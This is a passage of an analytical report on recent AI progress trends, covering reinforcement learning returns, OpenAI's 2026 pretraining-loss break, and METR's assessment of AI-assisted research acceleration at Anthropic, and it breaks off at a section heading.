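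Ord made a much more pessimistic estimate from OpenAI's charts for o1. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog summary of his exchange with Epoch AI, he calculated that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ten times the training would then match only about three times the inference. In the board game Hex, by contrast, ten times the training compute replaced about fifteen times the inference compute. Epoch objected that training methods have improved since and that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes. The missing numbers alone make the exact ratio unreliable.

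### Was reinforcement learning only catching up?

Even if further gains from reinforcement learning require steep increases in compute, a developer can make those increases quickly while this stage is a small share of total training compute. DeepSeek reported that the extra training for R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours, around 5% of the 2.8 million that V3 had taken. Increasing that stage tenfold would raise the total by only 45%, but a second tenfold increase would quadruple it. After that, the developer can increase reinforcement learning only as fast as its whole compute budget grows.

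On this argument, the acceleration was a one-time jump and should end once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute. OpenAI said it used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1. In July 2025 xAI reported using about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for Grok 4, so the easy growth was already over at xAI.

*METR Time Horizons* used this reasoning to predict a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Over two years, doubling every 3.5 months gives 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 at the older seven-month rate. The extra 3.4 doublings would make time horizons roughly ten times longer than at the older rate, equivalent to another two years of progress at that rate.

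The record ECI score kept rising at about the same rate after the earliest point at which, on this argument, it might have slowed. It rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.0 in August 2025, or 14.8 points a year, and then to 162.5 in June 2026, or 14.9 points a year. No model had beaten that score by mid-August 2026. Even with those two months included, the second period averages about 12 points a year, twice the rate for models without long reasoning. These figures are very hard to reconcile with a one-time gain that ended when Grok 4 appeared.

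Time horizons provided less consistent evidence. In the discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, one commenter pointed out that the horizon at an 80% success rate had risen rapidly up to o3 and then slowed to roughly its earlier rate, as the catch-up argument predicts. The 50% horizon showed no such slowdown. The two had previously moved together, and some METR staff suspected that noise was inflating the newest 50% figures. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that progress was still rapid but becoming harder to measure.

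The catch-up argument could still be right if another source of progress took over in time to hide the slowdown. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times faster in early 2026, so the later ECI gains cannot all be evidence of continuing returns to reinforcement learning. This explanation is less plausible for the second half of 2025, when loss was still falling slowly and the ECI record rose from 150.0 to 155.1 in four months. The prediction also runs to the end of 2027, so the slowdown could still appear.

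Reinforcement learning most likely produced a modest one-time jump in capability, then a faster rate of improvement that lasted at least until early 2026. After that, its contribution is hard to separate from that of better pretraining. If the ECI record rises 14 points a year from June 2026, it would reach about 190 by June 2028, while a return to 6 points a year would leave it at about 174. That 16-point difference is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

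## OpenAI's pretraining results in 2026: why loss began to fall faster

Between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI's models improved mainly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, while their pretraining loss barely fell. In November 2026, Pachocki published figures showing that the loss had started falling much faster early that year. If the faster fall lasts, it would affect most forecasts, because every later stage of training builds on the pretrained model. But OpenAI may only have been making up for two slow years, and part of the fall may be due to the choice of test.

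### What OpenAI published

The figures cover 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested each one after pretraining, before any further training, on the same sample of its internal code, which it keeps out of the training text. It reports the loss as log-perplexity, which is another name for the same quantity. A loss of 0.90 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.78 means about 46%.

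GPT-4.5 had reached a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, but o3, released two months later, was back at 0.902. Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3 and notes that GPT-5.5 had a loss similar to GPT-4.5's. So the first part of the 2026 fall only returned OpenAI to a level it had reached about a year earlier with a larger model. GPT-6.2 then had a far lower loss, and an unreleased internal model had a lower one still.

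Cotra and Denain of METR found that loss fell by 0.156 a year after February 2026. At that rate, it would fall by about 0.117 in the nine months to November, which would have taken 5.3 years at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year. Subtracting the nine months gives a jump of about 4.6 years, which is large partly because the earlier rate was so low.

### Fitting two lines to 13 models

A two-segment fit describes the data with two straight lines that meet at a break:

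loss = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − T)

Here t is the date and T is the date of the break. Before T the last term is zero, so the slope is b, or −0.022 a year. After T the slope is b + d, or −0.156 a year. To find the break, a computer tries many values of T, fits the other three numbers each time, and keeps the fit with the smallest total squared error. METR left the internal model out, so the fit has four adjustable numbers and at most 13 points.

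The second segment is so short that its slope depends heavily on the date of the break. If the break moves from February to April and the loss in November stays the same, the later slope becomes 0.19 a year, almost nine times the earlier one. If the break moves back to December 2025, the later slope is 0.13 a year, or six times the earlier one. According to Techkoll, METR has since given a range of about four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

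The points are also less independent than they look. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, which suggests that OpenAI built both on one pretrained model. If a company releases several products from the same base over a year, a chart by release date shows no change in loss that year, even if the company's pretraining improved. The steep segment could likewise consist of two or three one-time drops. The fit is good evidence that OpenAI's loss is now well below its old trend, but weak evidence that it will keep falling at 0.156 a year.

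### How much effective compute would the new slope require?

If a developer divides compute well between model size and text, the refitted Chinchilla scaling law becomes

loss = floor + k / C^0.178

where the floor is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, C is effective compute and k is a constant. Each tenfold increase in C removes about a third of the loss above the floor. If that loss starts at 0.40, three successive tenfold increases lower it by 0.135, 0.089 and 0.059. A company whose effective compute grows by the same factor every year should therefore see its loss fall more and more slowly. OpenAI's loss did the opposite, so either its effective compute began to grow much faster or something changed that the formula leaves out.

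To roughly estimate the required growth, we assume that loss was 0.90 at the break, that the exponent from general text also applies to OpenAI's code, and that better methods and better text act like extra compute without changing the exponent. OpenAI has not published a floor for its code, so the table includes results for four possible values.

| Assumed floor | Yearly growth in effective compute at the old slope | At the new slope |
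|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 5.4-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 16-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.5-fold | 61-fold |

Multiplying Ho and colleagues' figures for growth in training compute and efficiency across the field from 2014 to 2023 gives combined growth of about 14-fold a year. If the loss floor is 0.5, growth at that rate would lower loss by 0.15 in the first year, almost exactly the 2026 slope.

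The slope from 2022 to 2025 looks stranger than the one in 2026. At every floor in the table, the old slope implies that OpenAI's effective compute grew by only 15% to 53% a year. For loss to fall that slowly while effective compute grew 14-fold a year, the floor would have to be about 0.84, but METR's fitted line would already be below that by November 2026. A smaller exponent doesn't explain the old slope either. With an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, the old slope implies growth of 1.6-fold a year and the new one 45-fold. The calculation is therefore better evidence that loss fell unusually slowly from 2022 to 2025 than that it fell at a normal rate in 2026.

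Loss may have fallen slowly in those years because OpenAI preferred to release small models, which are cheaper to run for millions of users, as long as they predicted text about as well as GPT-4, rather than because it was unable to do better. If so, OpenAI could have achieved a lower loss with larger models, as GPT-4.5 suggests.

### Could the test have produced the break?

Ord was concerned that the shape of OpenAI's graph was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. A small sample is less of a problem here than in an opinion poll because every model is tested on the same code, so a sample that happens to be easy is easy for all of them.

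A few unusual tokens could matter more, because the penalty for a wrong prediction has no upper limit. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity however capable it was. Suppose 1% of the tokens in OpenAI's sample follow some internal convention, and older models gave each of them a probability of one in a million. A newer model that gave each a probability of one half would have an average loss 0.13 lower, which is slightly more than the whole fall between February and November. Nobody has shown that anything like this happened, and learning one convention would lower the loss only once, while the loss fell from one model to the next.

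Ord also objected to using code as the test text. Developers have emphasized programming more in training recent models, so loss on code could fall faster than loss on other text. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the figures as proof that pretraining had not stalled. He also expects some future gains to come from work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data.

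The most relevant evidence is Ivanov's study of open-weight models, which found that models that predicted code well generally also predicted web pages and other text well. He concluded that the choice of code doesn't matter much. This is reassuring, but it doesn't directly test Ord's objection. Ivanov's models varied greatly in size, and a large model will usually predict everything better than a small one. The correlation could therefore be strong even if one company's loss fell twice as fast on code as on prose. OpenAI could settle the question by testing the same 13 models on unpublished prose.

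Mowshowitz raised the possibility that the tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o distorts loss comparisons in the earlier years. Suppose a model has a total loss of 270 nats on a passage. If the old tokenizer splits the passage into 300 tokens, the loss is 0.90 per token. If the new one splits it into 270 longer tokens, the loss is 1.00 per token, although the model predicts the passage equally well.

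An uncorrected change of that size would hide 0.10 of real progress, more than the total of 0.07 that the old slope implies between GPT-3.5 and February 2026. Correcting for it would raise the early slope to about 0.05 a year and reduce the speed-up from sevenfold to threefold. A tokenizer change could have produced the 2026 fall only if OpenAI had switched again, to a tokenizer with shorter tokens, and there is no evidence that it did.

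OpenAI chose this test before seeing the 2026 results. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for machine learning, the GPT-4.5 team used internal code as its test of unseen text because public benchmarks had leaked into training data. But if researchers repeatedly keep whichever methods score best on this code, they will gradually favour methods that suit it, even though no model trains on it.

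Taken together, these problems could plausibly exaggerate the contrast between the two periods. They are much less likely to account for all of it.

### Two years of stored-up research and compute

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argued that publicly known events largely explain the break. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then solved the problems that had held it back, applied two years of ordinary research all at once, and used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw called this "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticised METR's analysis for leaving it out.

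The dates fit this explanation. METR's break falls in February, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, based on a guess about which model solved a well-known mathematical problem. The largest training runs last three or four months by outside estimates, so OpenAI had time for one or more larger runs after Spud, possibly overlapping.

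The hypothesis can also account for the size of the fall in loss between February and November. If the loss floor is 0.5, the fall requires about seven times as much effective compute. At the field's earlier rates, two years of research would make training about nine times as efficient, and two years of growth would make training compute about 22 times as large, so either would be enough. If the floor is 0.6, the fall requires 16 times as much effective compute, which the two together would still easily provide.

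The evidence for the stall itself is less direct. gw calls it common knowledge, and Brockman had an obvious interest in presenting a new model as the result of long preparation. OpenAI also trained at least one larger model, GPT-4.5, during those two years, which complicates the account of a stall. But OpenAI's later models had a higher loss than GPT-4.5 until 2026, so its release did not begin a steady improvement. The timing argument is also weak by itself, since a new training run every five or six months would be consistent with several other causes.

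Help from AI systems may also explain the faster fall in loss. If it sped up OpenAI's research, efficiency could have grown faster even without stored-up ideas. OpenAI's loss figures are not enough to tell the two explanations apart, because either would produce a steep fall in 2026. The catch-up hypothesis, however, also explains why loss was so flat beforehand.

### A break in loss but not in benchmark scores

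Benchmark scores did not start rising faster when loss began to fall faster. METR found no matching break in the trend of either the ECI or its own capability index, the MCI. The mismatch is surprisingly large. At the ratio implied by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 (10 points for a fall of 0.028), a further fall of 0.117 would add about 42 points in nine months. The record ECI score was rising by only about 17 points a year, according to an Epoch estimate that Ivanov cites.

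According to Techkoll, METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output comes from a research note that had received less review than METR's reports. Getting better at using additional output can raise benchmark scores while loss stays almost the same, and OpenAI's models have varied in how much of their improvement came from this skill and how much from lower loss. The combined improvement could have been smooth only if gains from using longer answers slowed at about the time that pretraining sped up. That is possible, but it would be a coincidence unless OpenAI had moved researchers or compute from work on longer answers to pretraining.

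A given fall in loss may now raise test scores less than it did between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Both of those models answer without long reasoning, and a stronger base model may add fewer points once reinforcement learning has already taught a model to work through the same problems. Ord's objection would also explain part of the mismatch, because a model that improves mostly at predicting code need not improve as much on a broad set of tests. If any of these explanations is right, loss falling seven times faster is a poor reason to expect abilities in general to improve seven times faster.

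### Anthropic's loss curve

A second company's figures can help separate industry-wide causes from those specific to OpenAI. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December 2026, in reply to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits to loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the curve runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models.

Loss levels cannot be compared between companies because each company uses its own code as the test, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. Claude Sonnet's loss of 0.279 was less than a third of GPT-4o's, but this does not make it a better predictor. oaoage adds that only the slopes can be compared. Even slopes need care, because a fall of 0.05 a year is a larger proportional change from 0.279 than from 0.90. It is safest to compare whether and when each curve bends.

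Anthropic's curve seems to bend in 2026 too, but less clearly. According to Techkoll, METR suggested that the difference is partly due to the years before 2026, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The catch-up hypothesis predicts this, because a company that never stalled would have no backlog to apply, so its curve would show a smaller break or none.

A stall at OpenAI cannot explain the smaller bend in Anthropic's curve. Both companies may have benefited from new chips, published research or AI assistance. Both may also have shifted their training towards code. Since both test on code, that shift could have bent both curves, so their agreement does not answer Ord's argument. OpenAI's break most likely combines a large catch-up with a smaller acceleration that Anthropic shared, though the evidence for the shared acceleration is weak.

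If the break had appeared only at OpenAI, it would be weak evidence about the industry's future rate. A company that catches up with its competitors doesn't change how fast the best available model improves unless it goes on to overtake them. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's comment thread begun in 2024, makes a similar point about the ECI. The record score began to rise about twice as fast in 2024 because of OpenAI's models alone, and Anthropic's models began to improve faster more than a year later. Each company doubled its rate once, so anyone who multiplied the two breaks together would have wrongly forecast a fourfold acceleration.

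### What each explanation predicts for 2027

The explanations give clearly different forecasts. The table starts with a loss of 0.78 in November 2026, calculated by applying METR's later slope to an assumed loss of 0.90 in February.

| Assumption | Fall over the next year | Loss in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The slope since February continues | 0.156 | 0.63 |
| Effective compute keeps growing at its 2026 rate, with a floor of 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.68 |
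| The catch-up ends and the average rate since early 2024 resumes | 0.059 | 0.72 |
| The slope from before 2026 returns | 0.022 | 0.76 |

The third row combines the two slow years and the fast nine months into one 33-month period, over which loss fell by about 0.161, or 0.059 a year. This is the natural forecast under gw's hypothesis, because it assumes the stall and the recovery roughly cancel out. A return to the old slope would require a second stall.

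Keeping loss on the steep line would be much harder than it was in 2026. If the floor is 0.5, reducing loss by another 0.156 in a single year would take about 90 times as much effective compute. Hardware spending alone could not supply that increase, so the first row requires large improvements in methods or text, or a floor well below 0.5.

According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Loss would then keep falling at 0.156 a year or faster, even if training compute grew no faster than before. That would count strongly against gw's hypothesis, since a backlog from two slow years should run out.

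OpenAI could narrow the range without waiting for 2027. Raschka asked for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date. If the 2026 models lay on the earlier models' curve, more compute would explain the fall. If they lay well below it, better methods or text would have to explain the gap. Davidson's proposed calculation would show how much of the gain remained at the previous year's compute. OpenAI's records of when its researchers first tested the improvements would show whether they were two years old or new, which neither the chart nor the calculation would.

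## Anthropic's faster progress since October 2025: AI assistance or more compute

Anthropic's benchmark scores began to rise faster in late 2025, a few months before OpenAI's pretraining loss started to fall faster. Anthropic's researchers increasingly use its own model, Claude, to help build later versions. If that help caused the acceleration, each better model could speed up work on the next. The cause could instead be a larger compute budget for experiments, in which case progress would stay fast only while the budget kept growing.

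The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Three weeks later, Karthik Tadepalli argued that AI assistance accounted for less than half.

### METR's access and Anthropic's redactions

METR worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The scores included unreleased models, which METR dated by when most Anthropic employees could first use them. METR neither requested nor received access to those models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly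 Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donations fund METR and that it takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this would protect information that could help other developers go faster. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark analysis fairly closely, but they can't verify much of the explanation.

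### How much faster?

METR's public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR calls AECI. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of comments on METR's graph, puts the later trend at about 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 15. One year at the later rate brings as much progress as 1.9 years at the earlier rate, which would put Anthropic about 0.9 years ahead of the earlier trend.

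| Analysis | New rate divided by old rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mainly from assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. These assumptions matter more as models improve, because once the best ones solve nearly every task in a benchmark, only a few hard tasks separate them.

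METR offered two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. nostalgebraist suggests instead that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused the whole break, speeding up Anthropic's progress as it had OpenAI's, only later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents were too weak at the time. A later start at Anthropic would also help explain the 1.4, since a baseline that includes OpenAI's models already contains one acceleration. However, Claude Sonnet had gained more than seven points without any fall in pretraining loss by February 2025, so this explanation works only if Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning much further later that year.

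Most of the METR team settled on "about twice as fast" for well-specified tasks, after also considering the evidence Anthropic redacted. METR said a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising.

### Did Mythos cause a level shift or a slope change?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, complicates the estimate. Anthropic charged about five times as much for it as for Opus, previously its largest line of models, and *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* takes this as a sign that the model was about five times larger. One unusually large model could produce only a one-time jump in capability rather than a lasting increase in the rate of progress.

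On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 points in February and Mythos Preview scored about 161 two months later. At the old rate, scores would have risen by 2.6 points in those two months. The other 5.4 points equal about four months of progress at that rate, a small jump compared with AlphaFold 2's or AlphaGo's.

Even a small jump can distort a slope fitted to a short period. Anthropic found a 1.86-fold increase in its rate of progress when it placed the break at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and a 4.28-fold increase when it placed the break at Opus 4.6, released about three months later. The second figure was higher because the line fitted after the break then covered little more than the step up to Mythos.

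A level shift of that size is too small to explain METR's whole result. Adding 5.4 points to a year at the old rate gives about 21 points, or 1.4 times the usual gain, while the new trend gives 29. The best evidence that something else changed comes from the unreleased models that followed Mythos, which scored too high to fit a single jump at Mythos with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue for the single jump.

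dprkay refitted the graph with a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it. This matched the data well, with the later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Researchers need time to learn to use a better model, and training its successor takes time too, so dprkay also tried starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview. The ratio was then 1.69.

The Opus models' scores also rose quickly. Leaving out Mythos gave a recent slope of 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. If both slopes continued, the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models, so at least one slope must change. dprkay suspects that Anthropic partly trained the later Opus models on Mythos's outputs. If so, the gain from one large model would have spread to smaller models over several months, making a level shift look like a slope change.

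A level shift of a few months combined with a slope about 1.6 or 1.7 times the old one fits the data best. The scores have wide margins of error, though, and the models released after Mythos cover only about half a year.

### Why METR ruled out training compute

If training compute multiplies by the same factor every year, it adds a steady number of points to the index, so it can accelerate the trend only if it starts to grow faster. Anthropic showed METR its compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and METR was confident that faster growth had not caused the acceleration. Public accounts support this conclusion, though they cover all of Anthropic's computing, not just training. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI data note, that this spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026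 alone.

Mythos Preview may still have used far more training compute than the Opus models released around the same time. dprkay tentatively suggests that Mythos Preview was on the compute trend set by Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. This would explain why Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7 even though training compute had not started to grow faster.

METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration applies to October 2026. If progress was then 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. In April, Anthropic had similarly attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human researchers who had no significant help from AI.

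The 80% is a subjective judgement, and METR called it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and another favoured a non-AI factor that is redacted in the published report. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI are also redacted. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

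AI could have this effect by letting researchers run more experiments. One researcher said in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Those experiments can lead to a better way to filter text, which improves the model through better data, or to a better training procedure, which improves it through a better method. AI labour therefore acts through the other causes, so a jump that comes entirely from better data can still be due to AI.

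METR found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw early signs of it doing so. So far, the acceleration has mostly come from people working with AI.

### Tadepalli's argument about research compute

Research compute is the computation that a developer uses for experiments, before and alongside the training run that produces a finished model. METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the central argument is that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to give them more compute, since ideas are useless until someone tests them. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

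software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Software progress is the rate at which methods and data improve, and labour includes work by people and AI. Suppose AI makes researchers three times as fast and the company also triples its research compute.

| | Labour | Research compute | Rate of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faster researchers only | 3 | 1 | 1.83 |
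| More research compute only | 1 | 3 | 1.64 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 3 |

On a log scale, faster researchers contribute 55% of the gain and compute contributes 45%. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80% and so attributes 44% to AI, 36% to research compute and the remaining 20% to everything else.

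The interviews offer some support. One researcher told METR that staff were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". METR also expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the following year, which Tadepalli takes to mean that Anthropic can add more. But neither statement shows how fast research compute grew. Tadepalli infers its growth from what a sensible company would do.

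That inference depends on the price of extra compute. Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them away from training and from paying customers, and each further chip may cost more than the last. In Tadepalli's model, the company keeps adding compute until the next unit costs as much as the progress it brings is worth. If the cost of that unit rises by a factor of 2^s with every doubling of research compute, AI's share of the joint gain is

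(0.55 + s) / (1 + s)

| Rise in the cost of extra compute per doubling | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 72% | 57% |
| 100% | 78% | 62% |
| 150% | 81% | 64% |

The last column multiplies the middle one by METR's 80%. A rise of only 15% per doubling brings AI's share back to half, so the claim that it is below half is fragile. Tadepalli's broader point holds up much better, because research compute accounts for about 16% of the acceleration even in the last row. That share would be higher if faster researchers and extra compute depended on each other more strongly than the formula assumes.

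Anthropic might also have been slow to move compute into research. Barlark reports that, according to Tadepalli, AI would get 80% of the joint gain only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best shift in compute after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe because allocating compute is one of the main decisions such companies make. The exponents for labour and compute are also uncertain. If labour counted for 90% and compute for 10%, AI would get nearly all the credit. But Epoch AI estimates that developers spend more on research compute than on staff, which is hard to reconcile with such a small role for compute.

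### Who gets credit for the extra compute?

Most of the disagreement is about how to assign credit for the gain. In the example with threefold increases, suppose that Anthropic tripled its research compute only because AI had made its researchers faster. Without AI, it would have had neither increase and progress would fall from 3 to 1, so AI deserves credit for the whole gain. If Anthropic would have tripled its research compute anyway, progress without AI would fall only to 1.64. AI would then deserve credit for the gain from 1.64 to 3, and compute for the gain from 1 to 1.64.

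Tadepalli's model assumes that Anthropic bought the extra compute because of AI, so someone asking what started the acceleration could accept the model and still attribute the full 80% to AI. But Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, so it could have paid for many more experiments even if its researchers had not become faster. Probably some of the extra compute was bought because of AI assistance and some would have been bought anyway.

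Keeping the two inputs separate is better for forecasting, whatever led to the purchase, because a chip shortage or a legal limit could hold research compute down while AI continued to improve. In the example, a threefold speed-up of researchers would then raise the rate of progress only 1.83-fold. Tadepalli draws a related policy conclusion, favouring rules that restrict research compute.

The accounting also affects whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Someone who counts the extra research compute as a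 separate input could disagree without disputing any of METR's measurements.

Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below twofold. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

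### From doubled progress to researchers ten times as fast

Research labour is only one input to progress, so AI must have sped up researchers by much more than it sped up Anthropic's models. Cotra estimates the necessary speed-up in four steps, each with its own assumption:

1. **Overall progress doubled.** Cotra assumes that AI caused most of the increase and that AECI tracks effective compute.
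2. **Methods improved two to three times as fast.** This assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate. If compute and methods had each contributed one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four would require three units from methods. If methods had contributed two thirds of the old progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra extends the range down to two because AI may have caused less than a full doubling.
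3. **Researchers became four to nine times as fast.** This assumes that labour and research compute matter equally and that research compute did not speed up. Progress in methods is then proportional to the square root of labour, so the two- to threefold gain has to be squared.
4. **The speed-up is now about tenfold.** This assumes that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Faster research uses them up sooner, and Anthropic's human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate, so help from AI must keep increasing just to maintain the new pace.

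Making staff ten times faster is worth more than having ten times as many, because large teams have to coordinate. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt calls this kind of gain "serial labor acceleration" and says he thought Anthropic's models were very unlikely to be providing even a fourfold acceleration.

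In informal polls in October, where people voted with emoji, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. This is close to Cotra's result, but METR treated the figure as very loose evidence. Workers can easily overestimate such a speed-up if AI helps most with tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

Anthropic's own conversion requires a much larger speed-up than Cotra's to double overall progress. In April its staff had reported an average speed-up of about fourfold, and Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that, or 40-fold. If progress is proportional to a power of labour, a 12-fold speed-up would then make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. The match between the poll and the tenfold estimate therefore depends heavily on how much labour is assumed to contribute to progress.

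Tadepalli's argument also matters most at the third step. With Greenblatt's exponents and no extra research compute, researchers would need to be 7.4 times as fast to triple the rate at which methods improve, slightly below Cotra's figure of nine. If Anthropic also tripled its research compute, they would need to be only three times as fast. The fourth step would raise the required speedup, but by less if research compute also kept growing faster than before.

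A record of research compute would narrow this range more than another staff poll. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting on how developers allocate compute and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's figures. Comparable figures going back to early 2024 would show whether research compute began to grow faster after October 2025, as Tadepalli's model requires.

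## What the cases share and how each explanation changes a forecast

The eight cases have no common cause. The table gives the best-supported explanation for each, how far ahead of trend the result was, and what happened to the rate of progress.

| Case | Main cause | Evidence for the cause | Years ahead of trend | Level shift or slope change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, 2015–2017 | New methods, plus far more training compute by 2017 | Strong | 2 to 5 at first, nominally 12 by 2017 | Faster progress for over a year, then slower |
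| Dota 2 and StarCraft II, 2019 | Huge amounts of practice, plus human games in StarCraft II | Strong | No comparable earlier trend | Unclear |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Training compute | Strong | 1 to 2 | Level shift |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | New methods | Strong | About 5 | Level shift, then a plateau near the test's limit |
| Language-model training, 2019–2025 | More compute and better text | Moderate, mostly from small models | No single jump | Long trend |
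| Reasoning models, 2024–2026 | Reinforcement learning with longer answers | Strong that pretraining was not the cause, moderate on the rest | 2.1 to 2.7 | Small level shift, then a slope change |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss, 2026 | Probably stored-up research and compute | Weak | 4.6 | Undecided |
| Anthropic, 2025–2026 | AI assistance and probably research compute | Moderate, with much of it redacted | 0.9 | Small level shift and a slope change |

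The sizes are only roughly comparable because each depends on its own scale and baseline.

### Patterns and exceptions

New methods explain the leads in Go and protein folding, while GPT-3 and OpenAI Five came mainly from scaling up existing methods.

Repeating a result usually took far less compute than achieving it the first time. KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the compute of comparable Go programs, and OpenAI retrained its Dota 2 program with a fifth of the original compute. Forecasters should therefore expect a gain to last even if budgets shrink, and competitors to match it fairly soon.

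The Go, video game and reasoning models all relied on practice that a computer could score. AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3 instead learned mainly from fixed collections of examples. Capability can therefore jump even in a field without a simulator, provided someone has collected the examples.

The clearest slope changes are in recent language models, where companies keep adding improvements to the same kind of system. But these changes are at most about two years old and could fade. The cases also can't show how often jumps happen, because they are well known for being sudden.

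### What has to keep growing

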